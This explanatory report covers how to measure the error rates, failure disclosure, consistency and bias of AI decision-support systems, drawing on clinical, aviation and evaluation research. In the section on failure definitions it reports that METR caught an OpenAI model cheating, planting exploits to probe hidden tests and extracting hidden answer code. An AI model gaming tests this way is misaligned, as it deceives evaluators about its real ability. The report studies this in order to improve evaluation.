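# Reliability of AI Decision-Support Systems: Measuring Errors, Failure Disclosure and Bias Under Load and Attack

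## What does it mean for a decision-support system to be reliable?

A decision-support system is software whose output people or organisations use to make decisions. Hospitals use such systems to spot patients who are getting worse, lenders to assess credit applications, and public offices to decide who should receive a benefit. Developers often describe these systems by one figure, the average accuracy over a set of test cases. Reliability is broader and covers how often a system fails, under what conditions, with how much warning, and for whom.

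In medicine, "decision support" is an official term. JD Supra's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*, an article on a legal news site, lists typical functions: recommending orders to a doctor, matching a patient's data to guidelines, sending safety alerts, giving reminders about preventive care and summarising records. US law treats only some of this software as a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the American drug and device regulator, gives examples of software that is and isn't a device.

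Decision-support systems commonly take two technical forms. One is the scoring model, which turns a set of inputs into a number. Hospitals, for example, use scoring models such as the Epic sepsis model to flag possible sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The software computes a risk score from measurements such as heart rate, temperature and laboratory results, and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold.

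A language model, by contrast, writes its advice in ordinary sentences. An agent, which is a language model connected to software tools, can also act, for example by looking up a record or changing a booking. Airlines use such systems for customer service. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a man asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to the chatbot, he could claim the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after the journey. He bought a full-price ticket to a family funeral, but the airline refused the refund because its actual policy ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada argued before a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay damages.

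Scores and alerts are easier to evaluate than written advice, because anyone who later learns the patient's diagnosis can tell whether an alert was right. Written advice can be partly right, or right but dangerously incomplete, so evaluators have to define what counts as an error before they count errors.

### The four outcomes of a yes/no decision

In the simpler case, a hospital runs an alert on 1,000 patients, 50 of whom are ill. The alert has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning it goes off for 90% of the patients who are ill, and a specificity of 90%, meaning it stays quiet for 90% of those who are not.

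| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 45 (true positives) | 5 (false negatives) | 50 |
| Not ill | 95 (false positives) | 855 (true negatives) | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

The system finds 45 of the 50 ill patients and misses 5. It also raises false alarms for 10% of the 950 healthy patients, which adds 95 alerts. Of its 140 alerts, only 45 are right, or 32%. Statisticians call this share the positive predictive value. For a nurse, it means that about two in three alerts are false. The negative predictive value, the share of patients without an alert who are well, is 855 out of 860, or 99.4%.

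The positive predictive value depends on how common the illness is (its prevalence) as well as on the software:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

With a prevalence of 5%, the formula gives 0.045 / 0.140, the 32% above. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the software would be right in 69% of its alerts in an intensive-care unit where 20% of patients are ill, but in only 8% in a screening programme where 1% are ill. So a hospital that tests the software in intensive care and then installs it on general wards can find that most of its alerts there are false, even though the software is the same.

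Overall accuracy does not show any of this. The system in the table classifies 900 of 1,000 patients correctly, so its accuracy is 90%. Software that never raised an alert would be correct for 950 patients but would miss every ill one. Lowering a scoring model's threshold usually catches more ill patients but raises more false alarms. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a missed case is than an unnecessary visit to the bedside.

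### What engineers mean by reliability

Engineers use "reliable" in a stricter sense than everyday speech does. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk guidance, defines reliability as the ability of an item to do what its users require, without failure, over a stated time and under stated conditions. Classical reliability engineering expresses this as R(t), the probability that no failure occurs before time t. For a decision-support system, a number of cases can take the place of time. The word "reliable" has no definite meaning unless the time or number of cases is stated. If a system fails on one case in 1,000, and each failure is independent of the others, it has about a 90% chance of getting through 100 cases without a failure and about a 37% chance of getting through 1,000.

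Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence. For the sepsis alert, such a claim might be that the system will alert staff within an hour of the first signs in at least 90% of sepsis cases over six months. The claim would cover the adult general wards of one hospital, with one version of the software and a working feed from the laboratory. The evidence would be a test on earlier patients and monthly checks since installation. If the claim left out the wards, the hour or the checks, nobody could say what would prove it wrong.

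A useful definition of failure is any output or action that breaks a requirement stated before the test, including a harmful omission. For systems that generate text, Pan and colleagues would also count a correct answer reached through unsound reasoning as a failure. That makes sense where an auditor or a doctor relies on the reasoning, though reasoning is harder to check than the answer itself. They also count it as a success when a system detects that its reasoning is unsupported and refers the case to a person. A sensible requirement therefore also states how many cases the system must handle itself, since a system that referred every case to a person would never fail but would help nobody.

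The conditions have to describe the whole system, not just the model. In an example from Pan and colleagues, a maintenance assistant's search component retrieves a superseded repair procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. The repair is wrong even though each part worked more or less as its makers intended. Evidence of reliability goes out of date for the same reason, since changing the prompt, model version or document store makes a different system. Pan and colleagues want operators to retest whatever the change affects.

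### Equal accuracy, different failures

Two hypothetical systems each sort a clinic's 1,000 referral letters into urgent and routine, and each gets 900 right. System A gets all 100 of the scanned handwritten letters wrong and makes no other errors, so the clinic can give those letters to a nurse and rely on System A for the rest. System B's 100 errors have nothing in common that anyone can find, so somebody would have to reread all 1,000 letters to catch them, and the clinic would have saved no work.

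Rabanser and colleagues point out that accuracy alone cannot distinguish such systems. It also does not measure how severe the errors are. They describe two file-management agents, each 80% accurate. One occasionally puts a file in the wrong folder, while the other has permanently deleted documents from a shared drive.

System A's advantage holds only if someone has discovered the pattern and the clinic can recognise a handwritten letter before the software sorts it. The pattern may also be unfair. If handwritten letters come mostly from doctors in poorer districts, System A will consistently disadvantage their patients.

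*New Paper*, a plain-language essay by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan on the same research, distinguishes a system's accuracy, meaning how often it fails, from its reliability, which concerns the nature of those failures. This is narrower than the classical use of "reliability", which includes the failure rate. A system that gives the same wrong answer every day is consistent, but no engineer would certify it. The narrower use, however, lets the Princeton group test whether agents that become more accurate also become steadier.

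Rabanser and colleagues also argue that a system acting on its own where the stakes are high would need an accuracy of between 99.9% and 99.999% before the nature of its rare errors stopped mattering. They doubt that agents built on language models are on the way there, though they offer this as a judgement and call their findings tentative. They are more lenient about tools whose output a person reviews. For decision support, that leniency is only partly justified, because a reviewer who accepts every recommendation catches no errors. JD Supra notes the FDA's warning that clinicians can rely too heavily on software recommendations, especially when time is short.

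### Ordinary variation, load and attack

A system that works in a quiet test may later face ordinary variation, load and adversarial pressure. For an airline's chatbot, ordinary variation includes customers asking the same question in different words, writing dates in different formats and making spelling mistakes. The chatbot is under load when a storm cancels hundreds of flights, thousands of people write at once, and the booking database responds slowly or not at all. Load also includes very long inputs and very long conversations. Adversarial pressure is a deliberate attempt to make the system fail, such as pasting in text designed to make the chatbot grant a refund that the rules forbid.

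These conditions need separate tests because a failure rate means something different in each. For ordinary variation, a tester can sample real questions and estimate how often the answers are wrong. Under load, the rate may change with demand, so the useful result is a curve. Its shape shows whether a system degrades smoothly or collapses, which is what Pan and colleagues want to know. The length of a conversation alone can also cause failures. Rabanser and colleagues recall that Microsoft limited the length of conversations with its Bing chatbot after long exchanges led it to invent facts and become hostile or emotional.

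Average error rates are a poor guide to how the chatbot will perform under attack. A wording that causes an error once in a million normal conversations may cause one nearly every time an attacker uses it to get the money. NIST therefore distinguishes resilience, the ability to return to normal function after an unexpected adverse event, from security, which also includes avoiding attacks and protecting against them. Rabanser and colleagues do not include attacks in their tests, so a good result on their measures is not evidence that a system is secure.

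### Error rate, failure transparency and bias

Even under a single set of conditions, a system with a low error rate can lack failure transparency or be biased. Failure transparency is the degree to which the system discloses its failures to its user and the operator discloses them to others. Bias here means that errors or recommendations differ between groups of people when no difference between the cases justifies it.

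Go back to the hospital with 1,000 patients and suppose that half are women and half are men, with 25 ill in each group. The system misses 5 ill patients. If all 5 are women, its sensitivity is 80% for women and 100% for men, while every figure in the table stays as it was. (Five cases are few. If the misses fell on ill patients at random, all five would land in one group or the other about one time in twenty.)

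When the alert misses a patient, the failure is silent because staff see nothing, just as they do when the system correctly finds that a patient is well. Another system might miss just as many patients but notify staff each time that it could not compute a score because a laboratory value was missing. Its sensitivity would be no better, but patients would be much safer because a nurse would know whom to check. The Air Canada chatbot gave a wrong answer and also failed silently. Rabanser and colleagues observe that nothing in its answer signalled doubt and that it had no way to pass a policy question to an authoritative source.

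A system can be reliable in one respect and unreliable in another. It can be wrong far too often even if its error rate is the same for every group, or disclose all its errors but make most of them at the expense of one group. NIST notes that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate, secure or fair, although these properties are harder to check in an opaque one. According to NIST, equal error rates don't guarantee fairness either, since a system with balanced predictions may still be unusable for people with disabilities.

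Testing has not covered these targets evenly. NIST's web page *SI measurement and evaluation* describes hundreds of evaluations since the late 1960s, which have typically measured accuracy and robustness. NIST lists bias and transparency among the measurements still under investigation. (The page uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where older NIST documents use "AI".)

### What aviation and nuclear power contributed

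Other industries worked out much of this before AI systems became common. Rabanser and colleagues surveyed standards in aviation, nuclear power, cars, railways and process control, and found the same four concerns under different names: repeatable behaviour, gradual degradation, known failure modes and bounded severity.

Repeatable behaviour means that the same conditions produce the same response. In reactor safety systems, the response must also come in time. In a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), Preckshot recommended timing analyses to prove that a plant's safety computers will meet the deadlines required for safety. Gradual degradation means that a system loses performance in steps as conditions worsen, rather than failing all at once. Aviation engineers test equipment against extreme temperatures, vibration and lightning.

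Much of our knowledge of failure modes comes from probabilistic risk assessment, which the NRC says was first applied in full scope in the *Reactor Safety Study* of October 1975. Analysts ask what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. They use an event tree to trace how the plant could respond to a starting event, such as a broken cooling pipe. For each safety system, they use a fault tree to work out which combinations of faulty pumps, valves and human errors would disable it. They multiply the frequency of the starting event by the probabilities along a path to get the frequency of that path, then add up the paths that end in the same damage to get the frequency of the damage. They pay special attention to any single problem that can disable several parts together. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* warns that the results are a range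 of outcomes, each with its own uncertainty, and cannot be reduced to a single number.

Bounded severity is clearest in aviation, where the permitted frequency of a failure falls as its consequences grow. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the American aviation regulator for makers of large aeroplanes, sets these orders of magnitude:

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
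|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

The FAA requires more than a low probability of failure. Designers must assume that any single part can fail on any flight, however unlikely, and must show that no such failure would be catastrophic. They combine backups, separation between systems, crew warnings, and designs that direct a failure towards a harmless result. A comparable rule for decision support would forbid any design in which a single wrong output could lead directly to irreversible harm. A recommended dose, for example, would always have to pass a second, independent check before it was given.

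Researchers disagree somewhat about how far the rest of this practice carries over. Pan and colleagues consider the established principles usable as a foundation if engineers reinterpret terms such as stress and repair. Rabanser and colleagues are more cautious about agents. The failure, the demand and the conditions in the classical definition all lack firm boundaries for an agent, because it may reach a correct result by an unsafe route, it may meet requests and web pages that nobody listed in advance, and the software around it keeps changing. They present their own measures as a first step towards that definition, not a substitute for it. How well the definition fits depends largely on the system. A sepsis score that reads the same measurements on the same wards fits it fairly well, while the operator of a chatbot that anyone may ask anything must first decide which questions it is meant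 to answer.

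## How is an error rate measured, and how many tests does it take?

An error rate is the number of failures divided by the exposure, which is the number of cases, runs or hours in which a failure could have occurred. The hospital alert in the earlier example missed 5 of 50 ill patients, a miss rate of 10%. Dividing 5 by all 1,000 patients would give a misleading 0.5%, because the other 950 patients were well and had no illness to miss. Evaluators therefore have to define both what counts as a failure and what counts as an opportunity for one.

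### What counts as a failure

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, rates them by their time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert would need for tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR estimates the expert's time for each task, then fits a logistic curve to predict the model's chance of success from that time.

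In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on a suite of software tasks. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. By cheating it means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task the model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to find out about the hidden tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon under three scoring rules:

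| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

Every row uses the same data. The estimates differ so much partly because few tasks are long. In January, the suite had 228 tasks, and only 31 of them would take a person eight hours or more (METR, 2026). Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It adds that the wording of prompts and task instructions can also affect how often a model cheats.

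How to score a task on which the model cheated depends on the purpose of the test. The attempt reveals little about the most the model could do. But anyone who plans to rely on the model's work has good reason to count it as a failure, since real work rarely comes with a hidden answer to extract. An evaluator who chose the scoring rule after seeing the results could pick whichever one gave the figure they preferred.

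The horizon also depends on the required success rate. A 50% success rate is a low standard for advice that people act on, and the 80% horizon, read off the same curve, is always shorter. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 8 hours and its odds of success halve each time the task length doubles. The odds are then 1 to 1 at 8 hours, 2 to 1 at 4 hours, and 4 to 1, or 80%, at 2 hours. A user who needs 99% success needs odds of 99 to 1, and could rely on the model only for tasks of about five minutes or less.

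### How precise is a measured rate?

A test covers only a sample of the cases a system will meet, so the measured rate usually differs somewhat from the true one. Statisticians express the uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true rate in 95% of repeated samples. If a system fails in a share p of n independent cases, the interval is approximately

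p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

A system that misclassifies 100 of 1,000 patients has a measured error rate of 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.1% to 11.9%. The interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of cases, so halving it takes four times as many cases.

The formula works badly when there are few failures or few cases, and the Wilson interval works better. For the alert that found 45 of 50 ill patients, it puts the true sensitivity between 79% and 96%. A hospital that reads "90% sensitivity" in a brochure should therefore allow for anything from one missed ill patient in 5 to one in 23. To estimate the sensitivity to within two percentage points, the hospital would need about 860 ill patients. If 5% of patients are ill, it would have to run the alert on about 17,000 people to find them, and on even more to compare groups of patients.

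### When a test finds no failures

A system can pass every test and still have a nonzero failure rate. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, start from a formula. If a system fails on each input with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in n inputs is 1 − (1 − p)^n, so the chance of no failures is (1 − p)^n.

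A tester who has seen a clean run can ask how large p could be before such a run would have been surprising. With 5% as the limit for "surprising", the largest plausible p satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, the left side is close to e^(−np). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean cases, a tester can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is under 1%. A claim of fewer than one failure in 1,000 takes 3,000 clean cases, and a claim of fewer than one in 10,000 takes about 30,000. A single failure during the test raises the upper bound to about 4.7/n, and the tester would then need about 47,000 cases to support the one-in-10,000 claim.

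The rule assumes that the cases are independent and come from the same conditions as real use, so it sets no limit on failures under deliberate attack.

### Can testing establish very low failure rates?

For aircraft software, testing would take impractically long. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system runs for about 10 billion hours on average before it fails. Engineers testing one copy would wait more than a million years to see a failure, and with 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years. One failure would still give a very imprecise estimate of the failure rate. Butler and Finelli noted that the cost of such systems rarely allows more than ten copies.

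Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion but did not consider the requirement unreasonable. A critical system that fails on average once per billion hours would have about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems. A requirement can therefore be sensible even when nobody can demonstrate that a product meets it.

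One way to get more from a limited number of tests is to extrapolate from debugging. As programmers remove faults, failures become rarer, and a statistical model can project the trend. Littlewood and Strigini applied such a model to a command and control system and found diminishing returns. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. This happens because testers first find the faults that cause failures most often. The remaining faults are harder to find, and fixing them improves reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

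Butler and Finelli made a similar projection for a small experimental program that would process one input a minute. They estimated that the programmers would have to remove 17 faults to reach one failure per billion hours, and that finding the last one would take 42 years, even with tests running a thousand times faster than real use.

Another approach is redundancy. Suppose three separately written programs vote on every output, once a second, and each fails once per million outputs. If they fail independently, the chance that two fail together within an hour is about one in 100 million. Without independence, the chance could be anything from zero to about 1%, according to Butler and Finelli. Proving independence would take as much testing as proving the reliability of the whole system. The same objection applies to a language model that checks another's work. Pan and colleagues cite recent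 experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so multiplying their individual failure rates gives a wrong answer.

Prior evidence, such as the clean record of a similar system, can also reduce the number of tests needed, because an engineer can count it as a number of imaginary clean cases. To claim fewer than one failure in 10,000 after only 3,000 real tests, the engineer would need prior evidence equivalent to another 27,000 clean cases, and would have to justify that figure. A tester with no prior evidence, who starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely and then sees n clean cases, should put the chance that the next n will also be clean at only about 50%.

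Stress tests are more promising for decision support. Pan and colleagues describe three ways to make failures appear sooner: running more task cycles, feeding in faulty or hostile data, and creating difficult conditions such as broken tools. Suppose a hospital's laboratory feed breaks in one case in 1,000, and the sepsis score misleads staff in one in ten of those cases. The result is one failure in 10,000 cases. A tester can estimate the one-in-ten rate by deliberately breaking the feed a few hundred times, and take the one-in-1,000 rate from the hospital's maintenance records, instead of waiting for 30,000 ordinary cases.

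This only works for causes that someone has thought of. Littlewood and Strigini argued that software fails because of specific and non-obvious combinations of events, whereas a metal part fails because some identifiable stress becomes too great. They concluded that combining all the sources of evidence lets engineers demonstrate higher reliability, though not enough for the most critical systems. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its most demanding level, yet recognises that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

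Most decision-support systems do not need a failure rate as low as one in a billion. Testing for a rate of one in 1,000 is feasible if the right answers become known anyway, as diagnoses often do, but much harder if experts have to judge every answer.

### Testing clinical advice

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) measured how often AI systems give medical advice that could cause severe harm. The cases came from 4,356 electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care doctor sends a specialist a question about a patient. Doctors looked for cases with enough detail and clinical significance, and changed incidental facts to hide the patients' identities. Specialists then approved ten cases in each of ten specialties.

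For these 100 cases, the researchers compiled 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a particular test or starting a drug. Three doctors independently rated each action on a scale from 1 (clearly harmful) to 9 (clearly needed). Recommending or omitting an action counted as a severe error if all three doctors considered that choice severely harmful. If they were not unanimous, the researchers moved the error to a milder category.

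A language model compared the written advice with these ratings. The model's agreement with doctors was about 0.80, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The doctors' agreement with one another was 0.78.

One case concerned a woman with advanced melanoma who had reacted severely to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab. Her doctor asked whether she could continue the drug. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older Google model, recommended going ahead with a slower infusion after preventive medication. Wu and colleagues present this as the weaker answer.

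Severe error rates ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% of cases across 20 language models and 4 clinical tools that look up medical sources before answering. The clinical tools had the lowest rates. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. A hypothetical adviser who recommended nothing had the potential to cause severe harm in 37% of cases. Every model did better, so a hospital where specialists are scarce could reasonably prefer imperfect advice to none.

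The figures describe potential harm if a doctor treated the advice as complete, not injuries to patients. The share of omissions also depends on a strict definition, under which the grading model often counted an action as omitted when the advice only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, some of which a doctor might provide without being told.

Wu and colleagues also produced ten variants of each case, changing details that should not affect the advice. This made 1,100 tasks, but not 1,100 independent ones, because a model that goes wrong on a case tends to go wrong on its variants as well. The intraclass correlation, which is 0 when versions of a case are no more alike than unrelated cases and 1 when they always give the same result, was between 0.5 and 0.85. With m equally related versions per case and a correlation of ρ, the standard adjustment is

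effective number of cases = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With 11 versions of each of the 100 original cases, the 1,100 tasks carry about as much information as 183 independent cases if the correlation between versions is 0.5, and 116 if it is 0.85. By the rule of three, a system that made no severe errors on these tasks might still have a true severe-error rate as high as 1.6% or 2.6%, respectively. Adding more variants would hardly help, since at a correlation of 0.5 the 100 cases could never be equivalent to more than 200 independent ones. Wu and colleagues therefore calculated their confidence intervals by resampling whole cases with all their variants, not individual tasks.

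### A fixed test or all similar questions?

A confidence interval also has to refer to a particular population. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a test's fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all the questions of the same kind that the test could have included.

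Suppose a system answers 200 questions ten times each, and is always right on 160 and always wrong on 40. Its benchmark accuracy is 80%, with practically no uncertainty, since another run would give the same result. Its generalized accuracy is much less certain, with a 95% interval of about 74% to 86%, because another 200 questions might have been easier or harder.

The difference comes from two kinds of variation. Let B be the variance between questions and W the variance between runs on the same question. With n questions and K runs of each, the squared standard errors are

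benchmark accuracy: W/(nK)

generalized accuracy: B/n + W/(nK)

Repeating the same questions shrinks only the term with W. Once a system answers each question consistently, an evaluator can learn more about its generalized accuracy only by adding questions.

Evaluators commonly average the scores and divide their standard deviation by √n to get a standard error. According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, this gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but unnecessarily wide ones for benchmark accuracy. Keller and colleagues propose a generalized linear mixed model. In its simplest form, the log-odds of a right answer equal the system's ability minus the question's difficulty, and the model treats the difficulties as random draws from a distribution. This adds assumptions, some of which evaluators can check against the data, but gives narrower intervals if the assumptions hold.

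The team tried the method on 22 language models and three tests: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (multilingual knowledge questions). On GPQA-Diamond, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A buyer who chose between them by their scores might be relying on a difference that results from the particular questions selected. Chemistry questions were especially hard for the models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were a poor guide to which questions the models got wrong.

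Scores also varied differently on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, even though a set of models averaged about 83% on both. The models answered each question more consistently in "Penguins in a Table", which has word problems about small tables, than in "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are valid, but their scores varied more from question to question. Repeating questions would therefore reduce the uncertainty more in "Formal Fallacies", and adding questions would reduce it more in "Penguins in a Table".

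Generalized accuracy still refers only to questions like those in the test, and a hospital's patients may be a different population. Doctors chose the NOHARM cases for their detail and significance, so Wu and colleagues warn against treating error rates on these cases as the rates that would occur in clinics.

### Counting failures in the field

Records from actual use avoid this problem because the cases are real, but exposure (how much the system was used) must also be recorded. For example, Pan and colleagues counted disengagements, or exits from autonomous mode, in self-driving cars that four companies tested on public roads in California between December 2017 and November 2019. They used miles driven as the exposure. The intervals below are calculated from their estimates and corrected standard errors.

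| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Monthly change in rate | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1% | −5.1% to +1.0% |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% | −9.1% to −4.7% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% | −20.4% to −6.2% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8% | −3.6% to +5.5% |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the fewest per mile, because its cars drove much further. Ranking companies by disengagements alone would have put it last.

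Pan and colleagues first estimated the trends with a Poisson model, which assumes that events occur independently at a rate that changes smoothly over time. If so, the variance of the monthly counts should roughly equal their mean. The variance was about twice the mean for Waymo and about three times the mean for Pony AI. Disengagements may have come in clusters, for instance, so that a month with 20 of them provided fewer than 20 independent pieces of evidence. To correct for the extra variation, they multiplied each standard error by the square root of the variance-to-mean ratio, 1.4 for Waymo.

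A fall of 2.1% a month would amount to about 40% over two years. The interval for Waymo just touched zero before the correction. After it, the data are compatible with a steady fall, no change or a slight rise. Pan and colleagues conclude that Waymo should have kept monitoring instead of reporting an improvement. The improvements at Cruise and Pony AI still hold after the correction.

Clustering could explain the extra variation, but so could changes in the fleet or the routes. The correction widens the intervals without identifying the cause. A disengagement is also not the same as a dangerous error, and counting disengagements misses hazardous driving when nobody took over. Similarly, a hospital that counted how often nurses overrode an alert would miss the wrong alerts that nurses accepted.

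### How bad are the failures?

Neither a low rate nor a falling one is reassuring if the remaining failures are disastrous. Pan and colleagues and Rabanser and colleagues both use the classical formula for risk:

risk = probability of a violation × average severity of a violation

Rabanser and colleagues give a severity of 0.25 to minor violations, 0.5 to medium ones and 1 to serious ones. Suppose one agent commits minor violations in 20% of its tasks and another commits serious violations in 5%. Multiplying rate by severity gives both a risk of 0.05. NOHARM uses steeper weights, with a moderate harm counting 8 times as much as a mild one and a severe harm 24 times as much. On that scale, the second agent is six times as risky as the first.

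The choice of weights can determine which system looks safer. Wu and colleagues chose theirs because the ranking of the models stayed stable when they varied the weights slightly. That stability is useful for a leaderboard, but it doesn't show that a severe harm is 24 times as bad for a patient as a mild one, and a hospital may reasonably value these harms differently.

An average that mixes rare disasters with ordinary performance can hide the disasters, even when its weights are well chosen. Rabanser and colleagues therefore leave safety out of their overall reliability score. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1% would still score well if safety were averaged with everything else. They treat any decline in safety as a breach of a hard limit. A useful report would therefore give the number of severe failures separately, along with the exposure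 and an upper bound on the severe-failure rate. If 300 cases produce no severe failures, the true rate could still be almost 1%.

Errors in opposite directions also need separate counts. Suppose two triage tools, which decide how urgently patients need care, each misjudge 60 of 1,000 patients. One misses 5 emergencies and sends 55 people to hospital unnecessarily, while the other misses 40 and sends 20 unnecessarily. Their error rates are identical, but the second tool is far more dangerous. NOHARM makes a similar distinction by measuring how much of a system's advice was appropriate and how many of the appropriate actions it included. Nearly all the models did worse on the second measure.

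### When the answer key is wrong

All these calculations assume that evaluators know the right answers. If 5% of the answers in a key are wrong, a perfect system will appear to fail in 5% of cases. Adding more questions of the same quality narrows the confidence interval but leaves it centred on the wrong value. If a system really fails once in 1,000 cases, a 1,000-question test with such a key would show about 50 false failures and one true one. Errors in the key can also hide failures when the system gives the same wrong answer.

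Experienced test makers expect to make corrections. When METR revised its suite of 170 tasks, it removed 15 and updated 53, changing the task definition, the estimate of how long the task takes a human, or both. The NOHARM specialists made minor changes to the recommendations or added missing details in 61% of the cases, although another specialist had already answered each of the original consultations. Medical questions often have more than one right answer, and some of these changes concerned completeness or acceptable alternatives rather than mistakes.

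Statistical estimates of question difficulty, such as those of Keller and colleagues, can reveal questions that are unexpectedly hard for every model, and an expert can then check whether the question or its answer key is wrong. Evaluators should also check a random sample of the answers marked correct. If they recheck only the answers marked wrong, they will remove scoring errors that make the system look worse and leave those that make it look better.

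## Does the same case get the same answer each time?

An error rate averages over cases, so it does not show whether a system treats the same case the same way every time. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline agent that approves a refund in three of five attempts and denies it in the other two, although the request and the policy are identical. Two customers in the same position could therefore get different answers. Testers can detect this inconsistency only by running each case repeatedly.

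Two measures summarise repeated runs. If a system solves a task with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, then for k runs

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs of a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. Evaluators average each over all the tasks in a test. Pass@k suits work where people can easily spot a wrong attempt. For example, a programmer can generate five versions of a function and keep one that passes the tests. Pass^k suits a service where every answer matters, such as one that five passengers ask about the same rule.

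Rabanser and colleagues use a third measure, outcome consistency. A pass/fail result with success rate p has a variance of p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when p is one half. Dividing the variance by this maximum gives 4p(1 − p), a measure of inconsistency that runs from 0 to 1. Outcome consistency is the remainder, averaged over all tasks:

1 − 4p(1 − p) = (2p − 1)²

A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and a task that succeeds half the time scores 0.

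Two systems with the same accuracy can differ widely on these measures. In the table below, the erratic system has a 90% chance of success on every task. The steady system always solves nine tasks out of ten and never solves the tenth.

| | Accuracy | pass@5 | pass^5 | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic system | 90% | 99.999% | 59% | 0.64 |
| Steady system | 90% | 90% | 90% | 1 |

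Majority voting can improve the erratic system. If it answers each yes/no question five times and takes the majority answer, it will be right about 99% of the time. Voting doesn't help the steady system, which gives the same wrong answer all five times. Where a system is usually wrong, voting lowers its accuracy. With a 40% chance of success per run, the majority of five runs is right only 32% of the time. The vote also has to come before any action, because an airline, for example, can't easily take back refunds it has already issued.

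### Fifteen models, five runs each

Rabanser and colleagues measured consistency, among other things, in 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, which involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, where an agent talks to a customer and can change bookings or issue refunds. The team used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24.

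Every model attempted every task five times. The team set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero wherever the provider allowed it. Some variation remains even at zero, partly because of how servers process requests. The team then varied the conditions by having GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task, making tools fail with a probability of 20%, and altering details of the tools such as date formats and the names of data fields. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence. A language model checked the records for broken rules, such as a refund of the wrong amount.

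Four of the twelve metrics calculated from the results measure consistency, one each for the outcome, the mix of actions, the order of actions, and the use of resources such as money and time. Suppose an agent reads a file, edits it and runs a test on one run, then edits, reads and tests on the next. The mix of actions is identical, so it scores 1. The order scores 1/3, because turning one sequence into the other means replacing two of the three steps. The resource score is e^(−v), where v is the standard deviation divided by the mean, so an agent whose costs have a standard deviation of half their mean scores 0.61.

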